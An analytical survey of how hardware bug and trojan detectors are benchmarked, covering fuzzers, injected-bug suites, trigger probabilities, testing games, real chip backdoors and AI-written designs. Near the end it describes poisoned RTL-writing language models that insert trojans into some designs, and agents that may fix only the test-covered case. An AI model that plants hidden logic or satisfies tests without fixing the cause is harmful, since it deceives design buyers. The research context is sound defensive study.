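The new tool finds 36 of the 45 easy known bugs and one of the five hard ones, a score of 74%. It finds four easy and nine hard unknown bugs, or 26%. Companies buy the tool to find unknown bugs, so the published score would be almost three times too high.

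*SymbFuzz* (2025) reports 14 previously unknown bugs in a set of open-source designs that included Ibex, CVA6 and Rocket, which other researchers had already tested heavily. The tool also found every bug that earlier tools of its kind had found, as one would expect if those bugs were easier to find.

The HACK@DAC results allow a rough estimate of how many original bugs the teams missed in PULPissimo. The teams found about half of the planted bugs and ten original ones. If they found the same share of both kinds, PULPissimo had about 19 original bugs, nine of them still undiscovered. This assumes that planted and original bugs were equally hard to find, which nobody has shown. In ordinary software, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared the two kinds with eight tools on 16 programs and found that planted bugs took less time to discover. If that also held for PULPissimo, more than nine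 original bugs would remain undiscovered.

Counting only newly discovered bugs avoids the old lists but can favor earlier tools. The first tool to examine a design can find the easy bugs, which developers then fix. A better tool tested a year later has fewer and harder bugs to find, so it may look worse. Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues (2025) therefore reject this measure in *Encarsia* and test every tool on the same injected bugs.

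### How Encarsia makes its bugs

Bölcskei and colleagues built Encarsia, a program that inserts bugs into processor designs, to compare processor fuzzers. A fuzzer generates many small programs and runs each one on both a simulation of the processor and a reference simulator that follows the instruction set's rules. If the results differ, the fuzzer reports a possible bug. The reference simulator is a golden model of what the processor should do, but it includes none of the processor's internal circuitry.

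To decide what to inject, Bölcskei and colleagues collected pull requests from open-source RISC-V processors and classified the bugs by hand. They studied 177 bugs whose effects software could observe, and assigned all of them to two patterns:

- Signal mix-ups: the code uses the wrong signal or expression. In Ibex, a designer used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one, and this allowed unauthorized access to debugging registers.
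- Broken conditionals: a condition is missing or wrong, often because the designer overlooked an exceptional case.

An earlier study of four Verilog designs, which Ah-kiow and Tan summarize, supports the same conclusion. Between 29% and 55% of the corrections in that study involved assignments, and 18% to 25% involved "if" statements. But the two patterns are so broad that almost any error in RTL code could fit one of them. The survey therefore supports the claim that Encarsia can produce most kinds of bug more strongly than the claim that it produces them in realistic proportions.

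The survey may also be partly circular. It covers bugs planted for the HACK@DAC contests as well as natural ones, according to the documentation in comsec-group's code repository, *Encarsia*, so some of its evidence about real mistakes may come from mistakes that contest organizers made up.

Encarsia works on an intermediate form of the design, between RTL code and gates. To create a mix-up, it picks two assignments at random and swaps the signals that feed them. For a broken conditional, it lists all the cases of a condition in a table, then deletes a case or makes one too permissive. Suppose a register should accept a new value only when the processor is in a privileged mode and the register is unlocked. If Encarsia removes the second requirement, privileged software can overwrite a locked register.

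Encarsia's random swaps make two connections wrong and may involve unrelated signals. A designer, by contrast, tends to confuse signals with similar names or purposes and usually gets only one connection wrong, as in the Ibex example.

Encarsia injects about 1,000 bugs of each pattern into each processor, and most of the work lies in choosing which to keep:

1. Run one short program on the altered processor, and discard the bug if the program fails.
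2. Use a formal tool to search for an input that triggers the bug and carries its effect to a place where software can observe it, such as a register.
3. Discard every bug for which the tool finds no such input.
4. Store the input with the bug as proof that it can have a visible effect.

The resulting collection, EnCorpus, has bugs in three processors: Ibex, Rocket and the more complex BOOM. Each file contains exactly one bug, so one bug cannot hide another, as happened in PULPissimo.

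This procedure doesn't depend on anyone having noticed the bugs first, but it introduces other selection effects. The short program removes the most obvious bugs, and the formal search removes those whose effects it cannot establish. In the open-source version, the search has a time limit and a maximum number of clock cycles, so a bug that needs a very long sequence of instructions would be excluded. Requiring a visible effect also excludes bugs that change only the timing. Dessouky and colleagues found one in the Ariane processor, where two kinds of memory error take different numbers of clock cycles. An attacker could use the difference to learn which memory addresses are in use, even though every result is correct.

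### What the processor fuzzers found

For Encarsia, Bölcskei and colleagues tested three fuzzers on 60 bugs, 30 each in Rocket and BOOM, with up to 24 hours per bug. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 25 bugs (41.67%), and Cascade found 24 (40%). Three of the four researchers had also developed Cascade, introduced in Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi's *Cascade* (2024), so the test does not seem to favor their own tool, although they found Cascade much faster than the others.

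*HiFuzz* (Wang, Fan et al., July 2026) repeated the test and added a new fuzzer that learns from earlier runs how to build better programs.

| Fuzzer | Original test | Authors' software container | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DifuzzRTL | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| ProcessorFuzz | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| Cascade | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| HiFuzz | – | – | 30 |

The second column comes from a ready-made software environment that Bölcskei and colleagues published so that others could repeat their work. In it, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz find three bugs that they had missed in the original test, even after several reruns. Bölcskei and colleagues suspect that different versions of the supporting software caused the discrepancy. Cascade finds one fewer bug than DifuzzRTL in the first column, four fewer in the second and one more in the third, so the test does not establish which of the two finds more.

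Tools with similar totals can also find different bugs. In the bug-by-bug results of Wang and colleagues, DifuzzRTL and Cascade both found 19 of the bugs. DifuzzRTL found another six that Cascade missed, and Cascade found seven that DifuzzRTL missed. Together they found 32 of the 60 bugs, more than HiFuzz found alone. HiFuzz found no bug that both of them had missed, so its advantage is that it finds most of their combined bugs with a single tool.

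None of the four fuzzers found the other 28 bugs, although each bug has a known input that exposes it. Together, the fuzzers found 20 of the 30 mix-ups but only 12 of the 30 broken conditionals. A mix-up tends to disturb ordinary operation, while a missing exception has no effect until a program triggers the exceptional case.

The project's web page, also titled *Encarsia*, gives several reasons for the misses. Fuzzers do not test the whole instruction set, and some bugs appear only in rare internal situations, such as a full buffer. Some fuzzers skip any program that might trigger a known bug, and these overly broad filters exclude programs that could reveal new bugs.

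The experiments also cast doubt on coverage, a common substitute for counting bugs. Coverage measures how much of a design the test programs have exercised, and many fuzzers use it to decide what to try next. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz found exactly the same bugs with this feedback switched off. The figures from Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion, although their own tool relies on coverage. On Rocket, HiFuzz reached about eight times as much coverage of the control registers as DifuzzRTL but found 12 of the 30 bugs, compared with 10 for DifuzzRTL.

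Wang and colleagues also ran HiFuzz on CVA6 to look for real bugs that Cascade and another fuzzer had already reported. It found all of them, compared with half of the injected bugs in Rocket and BOOM. The processors differ, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect from the selection effect, since the CVA6 test included only bugs that fuzzers had already found.

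### How these flaws differ from planted trojans

The table compares the three kinds of test material with the trust benchmarks of the earlier sections.

| | Trust benchmarks | HACK@DAC, planted bugs | Bugs from project records | Encarsia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the place | Researchers, often by searching for rare nets | Organizers, to cover the security features | Nobody | A random draw |
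| What keeps the flaw hidden | A trigger that ordinary tests rarely activate | The complexity of the design | No earlier test covered the case | One short program runs correctly despite it |
| What the label marks | The lines or gates of the trojan | The planted error and its security effect | The lines that the correction changed | The altered connection or condition |
| Evidence that the flaw can act | Often none | A complete attack using one of the bugs | In HWE-Bench, a test that fails | An input for every bug |

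Trojans and accidental bugs can be triggered equally rarely. Attackers design trojans that way, but a bug is rarely triggered only if the designer happened to make the mistake in a seldom-used part of the chip. The same mistake elsewhere would fail the first test. Testing therefore removes the easily triggered bugs and leaves the hidden ones in the finished design. Encarsia imitates this process only weakly, because it uses one short program instead of months of testing.

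Trojans and accidental bugs are also labelled differently, so they support different scores. Researchers can label the gates that a trojan adds, but a missing check has no gates, so they have to label the place where it should have been. For bugs from project records, they usually label the lines that the correction changed. In OpenTitan, 55% of the corrections changed a single file, but two changed more than 40 files because they altered a tool that generates code. Most of the lines changed by those two corrections were probably not wrong in themselves.

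False alarms are harder to count for the same reason. *LLM4SecHW* treats the corrected version of a file as free of bugs, but that version may contain other, undiscovered bugs. If a tool had flagged one of the 14 bugs from *SymbFuzz* a year earlier, that correct alarm would have counted as false. Measured precision on real designs therefore tends to be too low, while the selection of easy bugs makes measured recall too high. Encarsia gives only a detection rate, after a script has removed the fuzzers' false alarms.

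Encarsia's clearest advantage over Trust-Hub, where many triggers can never fire, is its proof that each bug can be exposed by a specific input. When a fuzzer misses a bug, that input would have revealed it. TRIT, which inserts trojans automatically, comes close to this standard. It checks that some input activates the trigger and that some input makes a change at the payload visible, but these may be different inputs, whereas Encarsia requires a single input that does both.

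## What a score on one kind of flaw says about the other

A tool that finds 90% of known design errors may find far more or far fewer than 90% of trojans. Shakya and colleagues remarked that defects can be modeled but intention cannot, which is a reason to expect little connection between the two detection rates. They were referring to manufacturing defects, but nobody chooses where design errors occur either.

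The remark is correct about models based on how often flaws have occurred in the past. Engineers can estimate how often a broken wire or a coding mistake occurs, and the estimate stays useful because mistakes do not change in response to the test. Past attacks are a poor guide to the next one because attackers may adapt to the test. Game-theoretic models treat an attacker's intention as a choice among flaws with different payoffs, but their results depend heavily on what the modeler assumes about those payoffs.

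### A complete defect test that misses a trojan

Kevin Kwiat and Frank Born, two retired US Air Force researchers, give an example in Electronic Design's *Simulation for strategic hardware Trojans testing* (2018). An AND gate has two inputs and one output, and each of these three wires could be stuck at 0 or 1, so there are six possible faults.

| Inputs | Correct output | Faults that would make the output wrong |
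|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Output stuck at 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Output stuck at 1, first input stuck at 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | Output stuck at 1, second input stuck at 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Output stuck at 0, either input stuck at 0 |

Testing the last three rows detects all six faults, so an efficient factory test leaves out the first row. Kwiat and Born then add a trojan that flips the gate's output only in that row, when both inputs are 0. The test therefore finds 100% of the single stuck-at faults but never activates the trojan.

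This trojan activates often. If each input is 0 half the time, it activates in a quarter of all cases, and ten random patterns would have a 94% chance of triggering it. The testers miss it because the attacker knows which pattern they will leave out. The trick would be less reliable on a real chip, since a gate deep inside the circuit would probably receive two zeros at some point while the testers were checking other gates.

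### A billion random tests

Most planted trojans rely on rarity instead. If each test activates a flaw with probability p, then n independent tests activate it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The table applies this formula to three activation probabilities that Shakya and colleagues published, and to two bugs. One is hypothetical and appears once in 100,000 tests. The other is the password check from the HACK@DAC contest that ignores one of its 32 bits.

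| Flaw | Probability per test | Activated within a billion tests | Tests needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical bug | 10⁻⁵ | Almost certainly | 460,000 |
| RS232-T1700 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁷ | Almost certainly | 29 million |
| HACK@DAC password check | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 21% | 20 billion |
| RS232-T1200 | 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8% | 54 billion |
| EthernetMAC10GE-T710 | 6.4 × 10⁻²³ | About 6 in 100 trillion | 7 × 10²² |

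At a million tests per second, the hypothetical bug would almost certainly appear within half a second, while RS232-T1200 could take 15 hours. RS232-T1200 and RS232-T1700 have the same host circuit and take control of the same output, the signal that reports a finished transmission. T1700 is activated by one pattern, whereas T1200 has a sequential trigger, which also depends on earlier inputs. According to the published figures, T1700 fires nearly 1,900 times as often.

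These figures may be too high for both trojans, because each trigger depends on a counter that may never reach the required value. The formula also assumes independent tests, which is not quite true when a trigger depends on earlier inputs.

The password check represents an ordinary coding mistake, yet it is almost as hard to activate by chance as T1200. A bug and a trojan with the same p are equally likely to fire under random testing. Intention matters when the flaw is placed, because an attacker can aim for a p at the bottom of the range, while a mistake can have any p within it.

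### Carrying an average over to another mix

A benchmark score is an average over the flaws in the benchmark. Suppose that these flaws fall into several kinds, that kind i makes up a share wᵢ of the benchmark, and that the detector finds a share dᵢ of that kind. Then

score = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Researchers can predict the score on a different mix by keeping the detection rates and replacing each wᵢ with that kind's share of the new mix. For example, the fuzzers tested on Encarsia's injected bugs together found 20 of 30 signal mix-ups and 12 of 30 broken conditionals, or 53% overall. If four out of five real bugs were broken conditionals, the predicted rate would be 0.2 × 67% + 0.8 × 40%, or 45%.

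Reweighting works only if the benchmark includes every kind of flaw in the new mix. Suppose it lacks the kinds that make up a share u of that mix, and the reweighted score for the rest is s. The true detection rate could then be anywhere from

(1 − u)s  to  (1 − u)s + u

If s is 45% and one real bug in ten is of a missing kind, the range is 41% to 51%, which is still useful. If all the real bugs are of missing kinds, the range is 0% to 100%. A collection of coding mistakes comes close to this extreme when researchers use it to predict how well a tool finds trojans made of added logic.

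The benchmark may have too few examples even of the kinds of flaw it includes. If broken conditionals made up two of 100 benchmark flaws but half of all real ones, half of the reweighted score would depend on those two flaws. Reweighting also requires the examples to be about as hard to find as real flaws of the same kind. That may be roughly true of coding mistakes, but it is less likely for trojans with 16-input triggers, because an attacker can choose 16 signals that make the trigger especially hard to find.

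### When somebody chooses the flaw

Suppose an attacker could place a trojan in any of ten parts of a chip. A detector catches 99% of the trojans in nine of them and 10% in the last. Its average is

(9 × 0.99 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.901

The detector would score 90% on a benchmark with equal numbers of trojans in each part. But an attacker who knows which part the detector handles worst has only a 10% chance of getting caught, so the relevant figure is the lowest detection rate for any part.

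The average is also a poor guide for improving the detector. Raising the nine high rates from 99% to 100% brings the average to 91% but makes this attacker no more likely to get caught. Raising the low rate from 10% to 50% brings the average to 94% and makes the attacker five times as likely to get caught.

An attacker who knew nothing about the detector and picked a part at random would face the average detection rate of 90%. If half of all attackers knew the weak spot and the others picked at random, the detector would catch about 50%. Security engineers usually plan for the informed attacker. Electronic Design applies the mathematician Claude Shannon's 1949 maxim, "The enemy knows the system," to chip testing. Assuming an informed attacker is realistic for published detectors and public benchmarks, because an attacker can download both and look for the weak spots.

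Detection results often differ greatly between placements. Xiao and colleagues tested a random forest that did much worse on some unfamiliar host families than on others, and the detectability score of one 12-gate trojan depended strongly on where it was placed in the Ethernet controller. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TrojanGYM* that graph-based detectors missed up to 68.75% of planted trojans after revisions that used the detectors' feedback.

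The minimum detection rate is harder to measure than the average. If a detector's true rate is 90% in each of ten parts, and researchers test ten trojans per part, there is a 52% chance that at least one part will show a rate of 70% or less by luck. A low result therefore needs a second test with new trojans. Even the lowest true rate among the tested placements is only an upper limit on the worst-case rate, since an attacker may find a placement that nobody has tested.

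### Testing as a game

According to *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Charles Kamhoua and colleagues were the first to study trojan testing as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Kamhoua summarizes the work in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Survivability Through Optimizing Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017). A malicious manufacturer or designer decides which class of trojan to plant, and a tester who cannot check for everything decides which classes to check for. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In this game both sides have to randomize their choices, because either could exploit a predictable opponent.

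*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which an attacker plants one of four types of trojan and the tester can check each chip for two of them. If the tester checks for the right type, the test always finds the trojan and the attacker pays a fine of 8. Otherwise, the trojan does its damage and the attacker gains as much as the tester loses.

| Type | Damage | Attacker plants it | Tester checks for it |
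|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 32% | 35% |
| B | 2 | 29% | 42% |
| C | 4 | 24% | 52% |
| D | 12 | 15% | 71% |

The last column adds up to 200% because the tester checks for two types at a time. The attacker's percentages follow from a simple condition. Checking for a type improves the tester's result by the fine plus the damage, F + V, whenever the attacker has planted that type. If the attacker plants it with probability q, the average benefit of checking is

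q × (F + V)

At equilibrium this benefit is the same for all four types. If it were higher for one type, the tester would always check for that type and the attacker would stop planting it. The probabilities must therefore be in the ratio 1/9 : 1/10 : 1/12 : 1/20, which gives 14.5% for type D. Saad and colleagues report 16%, but their four figures add up to 101%.

The attacker thus plants the most damaging trojan least often, because the tester checks for it most often. The equilibrium also protects the tester much better than two obvious alternatives do.

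| Tester's policy | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's average gain | Score on a balanced benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check for C and D | B | 2 | 50% |
| Choose two types at random, with equal odds | D | 2 | 50% |
| Equilibrium | Any type | −2.2 | 50% |

Each of the three policies checks for two of the four types, so each would find half the trojans in a benchmark with equal numbers of A, B, C and D. Their average scores would be the same, even though one policy makes the attacker lose and the other two let the attacker win.

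Kamhoua also reports that fines, together with a minimum number of tested classes, can deter attackers. In the example, a fine of 8 leaves the attacker an average gain of 0.7 if the tester can check for only one type, but an average loss if the tester can check for two. When the tester checks for two types, the attacker breaks even at a fine of about 3.1. Above that, a rational attacker would prefer to plant nothing, although the game does not include this option.

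The tests in this game never miss the type they look for. In *Hardware Trojan Testing with Hierarchical Trojan Types Under Cognitive Biases*, Nan and Brahma consider tests that sometimes miss it. One of their examples has two classes with five types each. The damage is 20 for the first class and 10 for the second, the fine is 200, and a test for the right type succeeds half the time. The tester then checks the more damaging class 72% of the time, compared with 60% if the tests were perfect. Since the tester checks for only one type in ten and a test for the right type fails half the time, the tester finds only about 5% of the trojans, and the attacker still profits on average despite the fine.

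If some types of trojan are harder to detect than others, the attacker chooses them more often. Suppose that in the four-type example the test for type A works only half the time, while the other tests remain perfect. The attacker then plants type A 49% of the time instead of 32%. The shares needed for reweighting therefore depend on the detection rates when the flaws come from an attacker. An attacker may well switch to a different trojan when a company buys a new detection tool, whereas designers keep making the same kinds of mistakes.

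Real attackers may not calculate so carefully. Saad and colleagues also model people who exaggerate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. At the setting they use for both players, a 1% chance counts as 12% and a 71% chance as 56%. Attackers who misjudge probabilities this way plant the less damaging types A and B more often than they would at the ordinary equilibrium.

All of these results depend on invented payoffs. Saad and colleagues say that no empirical data exist for such a game and that they chose the damage values as illustrations. A fine also requires the buyer to prove who planted the trojan, which would be difficult if a vendor, a design house and a foundry had all worked on the chip. The game is also not realistically zero-sum, because a thief who steals a key may gain much less than it costs the victim to replace every affected device.

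The list of trojan types is another weak point. The tester's strategy is optimal against A, B, C and D, but the attacker may invent a fifth type, and the game gives no detection rate for it. Learning from past attacks does not fully solve this problem. *The Seeker's Dilemma* describes a later game in which the defender first observes the attacker and then uses what it has learned, but the attacker can "play dumb" in the first stage and behave differently in the second.

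### What bug collections leave out

Bug collections can make a tool look better at detecting trojans than it is, because they favor flaws that are easy to notice. Some trojans don't affect the results a tool checks. For example, if a trojan leaks a key through small changes in power consumption, every program still gives correct results, so a processor fuzzer reports nothing even while the trojan is active. Encarsia's bugs all have effects that software can observe, so a fuzzer's score on them doesn't show whether it can detect such leaks.

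A bug score can also make a good trojan detector look useless. Suppose a company sends its RTL code to a contractor for synthesis and then uses a formal tool to compare the resulting netlist with the code. The tool can reveal any change the contractor made to the circuit's logical function, so it would score close to 100% on trojans of that kind. It would score 0% on the company's own design errors, because they are in both versions. The microscope inspection by Puschner and colleagues would likewise accept any mistake already in the layout file.

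### What trojan suites leave out

*Trojan Playground* objects that existing trojan benchmarks reflect their designers' habits, especially that of choosing wires that seldom change value. Developers then tune their detectors to such trojans. Four of the six detection methods it surveys rely mainly on switching activity. A detector of this type may do well on Trust-Hub but miss ordinary errors in constantly active parts of the circuit.

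FANCI, the tool that looks for wires whose inputs seldom affect them, illustrates the problem. Suppose a register should accept a new value only if the processor is in a privileged mode and the register is unlocked:

accept = privileged AND unlocked

Flipping either input changes the output half the time, so both control values are 1/2. Now suppose the designer forgets the lock:

accept = privileged

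The control value of the remaining input is 1. FANCI flags low values as suspicious, so it would rate the faulty version less suspicious than the correct one. A detector that classifies gates has a similar problem, because the mistake removed a gate and left nothing to flag. If the designer had instead connected the wrong signal, the gate would still be there and look normal.

If the password is fixed, a correct 32-bit password check has control values of 2⁻³¹, and the faulty 31-bit version has values of 2⁻³⁰. FANCI would probably flag both, so its alarm would lead an engineer to the right place but would remain after the engineer fixed the bug. Whether this counts as a detection depends on the scoring rules. A test that includes the corrected version would count the alarm on that version as false.

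No published study seems to have run one tool on both trojans and accidental hardware bugs and compared the two scores. Such a study would need both kinds of flaw in the same host circuits, similarly likely to activate and with similarly visible effects. It would also need an input that demonstrates each flaw, clean copies of the circuits, and equal computing time for both kinds. If the tool's true detection rates were 50% for one kind and 25% for the other, a study with about 58 trojans and 58 bugs would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 significance level.

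If the tool scored equally well on trojans and bugs matched for rarity and visibility, researchers could reasonably use bugs to estimate how well it finds similar trojans. A large difference would suggest that the tool responds to something other than those properties, such as the shape of the logic that people add when they plant a trojan. Equal scores would support the estimate only within the tested range of rarity, and an attacker could plant a rarer trojan.

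### Flaws whose purpose is uncertain

Researchers who build a benchmark know which flaws are trojans because they planted them. For flaws in commercial chips, they have to infer their purpose from the design and what the manufacturer says.

In August 2024 the French security company Quarkslab reported a hardware backdoor in the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless cards. Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the chip in 2020 as an unlicensed equivalent of MIFARE Classic, a card technology that organizations often use for door access. The chip had special protection against all known attacks that need only the card. According to SecurityWeek, the backdoor allows authentication with a key unknown to the card's owner. Teuwen's paper *MIFARE Classic* gives the technical account. Anyone who knows about the backdoor can obtain all the user's keys after a few minutes with the card, according to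 a passage from the paper that Security Affairs quotes. The same passage mentions a second backdoor key, which Teuwen found in older cards from several manufacturers.

Somebody almost certainly put a separate login with its own key there on purpose. But Shakya and colleagues define a trojan as both intentional and malicious, and the chip is much weaker evidence of malice than of intent. A manufacturer might want such access for factory testing or for recovering locked cards, and might keep it secret because publishing it would make the cards worthless as a security product. The danger to buyers is the same whether or not the manufacturer meant harm, since anyone who learns the key can use it.

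Teuwen's methods included fuzzing, according to CyberInsider, so a technique that engineers use to find accidental bugs helped to uncover a deliberate feature. MIFARE Classic keys have 48 bits, so a random guess is right about once in 2.8 × 10¹⁴ attempts. That is roughly 24,000 times less likely than triggering RS232-T1200, based on its published trigger probability. The discovery suggests that a structured search can find a feature that random testing would miss, but one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

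GhostWrite, a flaw in the XuanTie C910 and C920 processors from Alibaba's chip company T-Head, became public in the same month. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found it by running the same instructions on several processors and comparing the results. Certain instructions write directly to physical memory, bypassing the protection that normally separates programs from one another. An ordinary program can use them to take over the whole computer.

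The CISPA researchers described GhostWrite as a design bug, which is the more plausible explanation. The flaw requires no secret value, so anyone who discovers the instructions can use them, whereas an attacker would usually want to keep others out. This argument is not conclusive, because a flaw that looks like a mistake is also easier to deny. GhostWrite is as harmful as many planted trojans, but a benchmark would probably list it as an accidental bug.

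The third case was mainly a dispute over wording. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced that it had found 29 undocumented commands in the ESP32, a cheap chip that provides Wi-Fi and Bluetooth in a great many household devices. The commands allow software to read and change the chip's memory, among other things. Tarlogic first called them a backdoor and then, after criticism, a "hidden feature". The manufacturer, Espressif, said they were debugging commands and that nobody could use them over Bluetooth alone to break into a device.

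Espressif's explanation is credible, since engineers need such commands during development and an attacker must already control software on the device to use them. When Tarlogic changed its description of the commands, a benchmark that sorted flaws by intention would have had to move the ESP32 to another category, although the chip had not changed, and the scores for both categories would have changed too. Sorting flaws by how often they activate, who can trigger them and what they expose would avoid this problem. It would put the ESP32 commands with flaws that require control of the device's software, and GhostWrite with flaws that any program can trigger.

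## Testing detectors for chip designs written by AI

It is even harder to tell whether a flaw is intentional when an AI model wrote the design. The flaw may be an ordinary mistake, malicious logic that somebody taught the model to write, or an error that remained because the model stopped revising the design once it passed the available tests. Existing test material resembles some of these flaws much more closely than others.

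### How much of a chip AI now writes

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that designed a processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. An agent is a language model that plans its work and uses software tools on its own. This one worked from 219 words of user instructions, the instruction-set manuals and Spike, a simulator that served as the reference. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, then produced a layout. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) presented four designs by an improved agent, including an AES encryption core and VerTQ, a language-model accelerator that took about 80 hours.

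In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, another AI accelerator. Two people wrote the specification, and an AI system did the rest in under two weeks. The company's agents later designed Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026).

The best-documented project is a unit for post-quantum cryptography, which covers encryption and signatures intended to withstand quantum computers. In *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) logged 232 tasks they gave to an AI assistant. It met the acceptance criterion in 166 of them (71.6%), sometimes after human corrections. A person reviewed all its output and had to correct something in 88 of the 179 tasks for which the log showed whether corrections were made.

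| Design | Furthest stage | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| VerCore | Layout | Comparison with Spike on test programs |
| VerTQ | Layout for an FPGA | Comparison with Python models |
| AES core | Layouts for an FPGA and a 7-nanometer process | Standard test vectors and about 100,000 random ones |
| Redwood | Running on an FPGA | Tests and formal proofs, also written by AI |
| Frostbite | Layout | Tests against a software model of the chip |
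| Post-quantum unit | In use on an FPGA | Comparison with a Python reference on random inputs |

An FPGA is a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture. A design that runs on one has passed a test on real hardware, but its owner can still correct mistakes cheaply. None of these projects reported manufacturing a custom chip. Peddie (2026) calls Redwood "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

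Large companies use AI alongside human designers. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño chip as an example of AI taking part in design and verification. It reports that the chip took about nine months to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, but a short schedule does not show how much of the RTL AI wrote. The design software company Synopsys plans to make a set of seven chip-design agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026).

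### Ordinary mistakes

*CPU-Eval* (Iwata, Masuda and Ishihara, 2026) measured how often current models make mistakes in realistic hardware code. Seven models were asked to write each of 339 modules from a specification. The modules came from six open-source processors, including Ibex, CVA6 and BOOM. The benchmark puts each generated module into its processor, runs programs on it and compares the results with a reference.

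On average, 31% of single attempts passed, compared with 76% on VerilogEval, an older benchmark of short exercises. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed about 63% (calculated from its results on the six processors), compared with 93% on VerilogEval. Agents that can run tests and correct their code should do better than these single attempts.

In one example, a model wrote Ibex's arithmetic unit but dropped the highest bit of two numbers used in division, so the processor calculated −6 instead of −7. The mistake resembles the HACK@DAC password check that ignored one of its 32 bits, and it would also fit Encarsia's "signal mix-up" pattern. Suites of accidental bugs are therefore reasonable for testing whether detectors catch such mistakes.

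However, they may not contain the right mixture. Park and colleagues recorded the type of human correction for 87 tasks, 24 of which involved errors in RTL logic or race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. Krishna and colleagues also saw models reason about Verilog as if its lines ran one after another, although in hardware many operations happen at once. Encarsia changes connections and conditions, so it probably includes few errors in which the right value arrives in the wrong clock cycle.

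A more representative suite could use the models' own failures. The rates that Iwata and colleagues published imply ten attempts per module and model, or 23,730 in total, of which about 16,000 failed. Many of these failures would be too easy for a useful detector test, since some probably did not compile and the others failed ordinary test programs.

### Malicious logic from a poisoned model

A design house may prefer to run a specialized RTL model on its own computers. *RTLGuard* (2026) points out that the company may then depend on an outside supplier for the model. If an attacker has added malicious examples to the model's training data, it may write normal code for most requests but insert a trojan in others. Mankali and colleagues demonstrated this threat in *RTL-Breaker* (2025).

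Defenses so far focus on the model. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that its method of generating code reduced the average success rate of such attacks from 89% to under 2% on three models. It leaves attacks that adapt to the defense to future work. *RTLGuard* instead retrains a poisoned model with guidance from a second model. Neither result shows how often a trojan detector would find malicious code that got past these defenses.

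For the buyer of the finished design, a poisoned model is a compromised design tool, which belongs to attack model C. Trust benchmarks are the closest test material, because a poisoned model also produces deliberate trojans. The designs in *TrojanLoC* are an even closer match in one respect, because GPT-4.1 wrote their trojans.

The trojans GPT-4.1 wrote may still differ from those a poisoned model would write. GPT-4.1 received an open request for a trojan in each design, whereas a poisoned model would reproduce patterns from the attacker's examples. The poisoned model's trojans may therefore be more alike, which would make the others easier to find once one is found. An attacker could also choose examples that a known detector misses, so the detector could score far worse on this attack than its benchmark average.

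### Errors that survive repeated revision

Agents usually run tests, read the failures and revise the design until it passes. This removes many errors, but those that the tests cannot reveal stay in. Suppose that a share c of a model's drafts are correct, and that a wrong draft passes the tests with probability e. If the model writes independent drafts until one passes, the share of accepted designs that are wrong is

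(1 − c)e / (c + (1 − c)e)

If each attempt at a design has a 30% chance of being correct, and a wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, 19% of the accepted designs are wrong. If the chance of a correct attempt is 60%, the share falls to 6%. The same tests therefore give less assurance about a weaker designer's work. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real revisions are not, because the agent sees which test failed. It may correct the cause of the failure or only the case that the test covers.

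Several studies have taken generated designs that passed one check and applied a stronger one.

| Study and models | First check | Stronger check | Share that failed the stronger check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, GPT-4 | Test bench written by the model | The benchmark's own evaluation | 22% to 29% |
| Tan and colleagues, GPT-4 with coverage feedback | Improved test bench | The benchmark's own evaluation | Under 9% |
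| *CktFormalizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol, VerilogEval | Simulation of the RTL | Simulation of the gates after synthesis | 3% |
| *CktFormalizer*, GPT-5.6 Sol, RTLLM | Simulation of the RTL | Simulation of the gates after synthesis | 19% |
| Ghorab and colleagues, open models from 2025 | The original project's test bench | Formal equivalence with the original | Over 70% |

The first two rows come closest to the situation in the formula. In *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a Python version of each circuit and derived tests from it. A second model then wrote the Verilog and revised it whenever a test failed. Telling the first model which parts of the Python code its tests had missed made the tests much better. GPT-4 is an old model, so the improvement is more informative than the exact rates.

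*CktFormalizer* (2026) tested a recent model with up to 100 turns per problem. Its percentages for RTLLM, a set of 50 small designs, correspond to 37 designs that worked as RTL, 30 of which still worked after synthesis into gates. Of the other seven, one failed to synthesize and six behaved differently afterward. Trust-Hub's AES-T800 also changed its behavior after synthesis, which suggests that simulating the gates is worthwhile for AI-written designs too.

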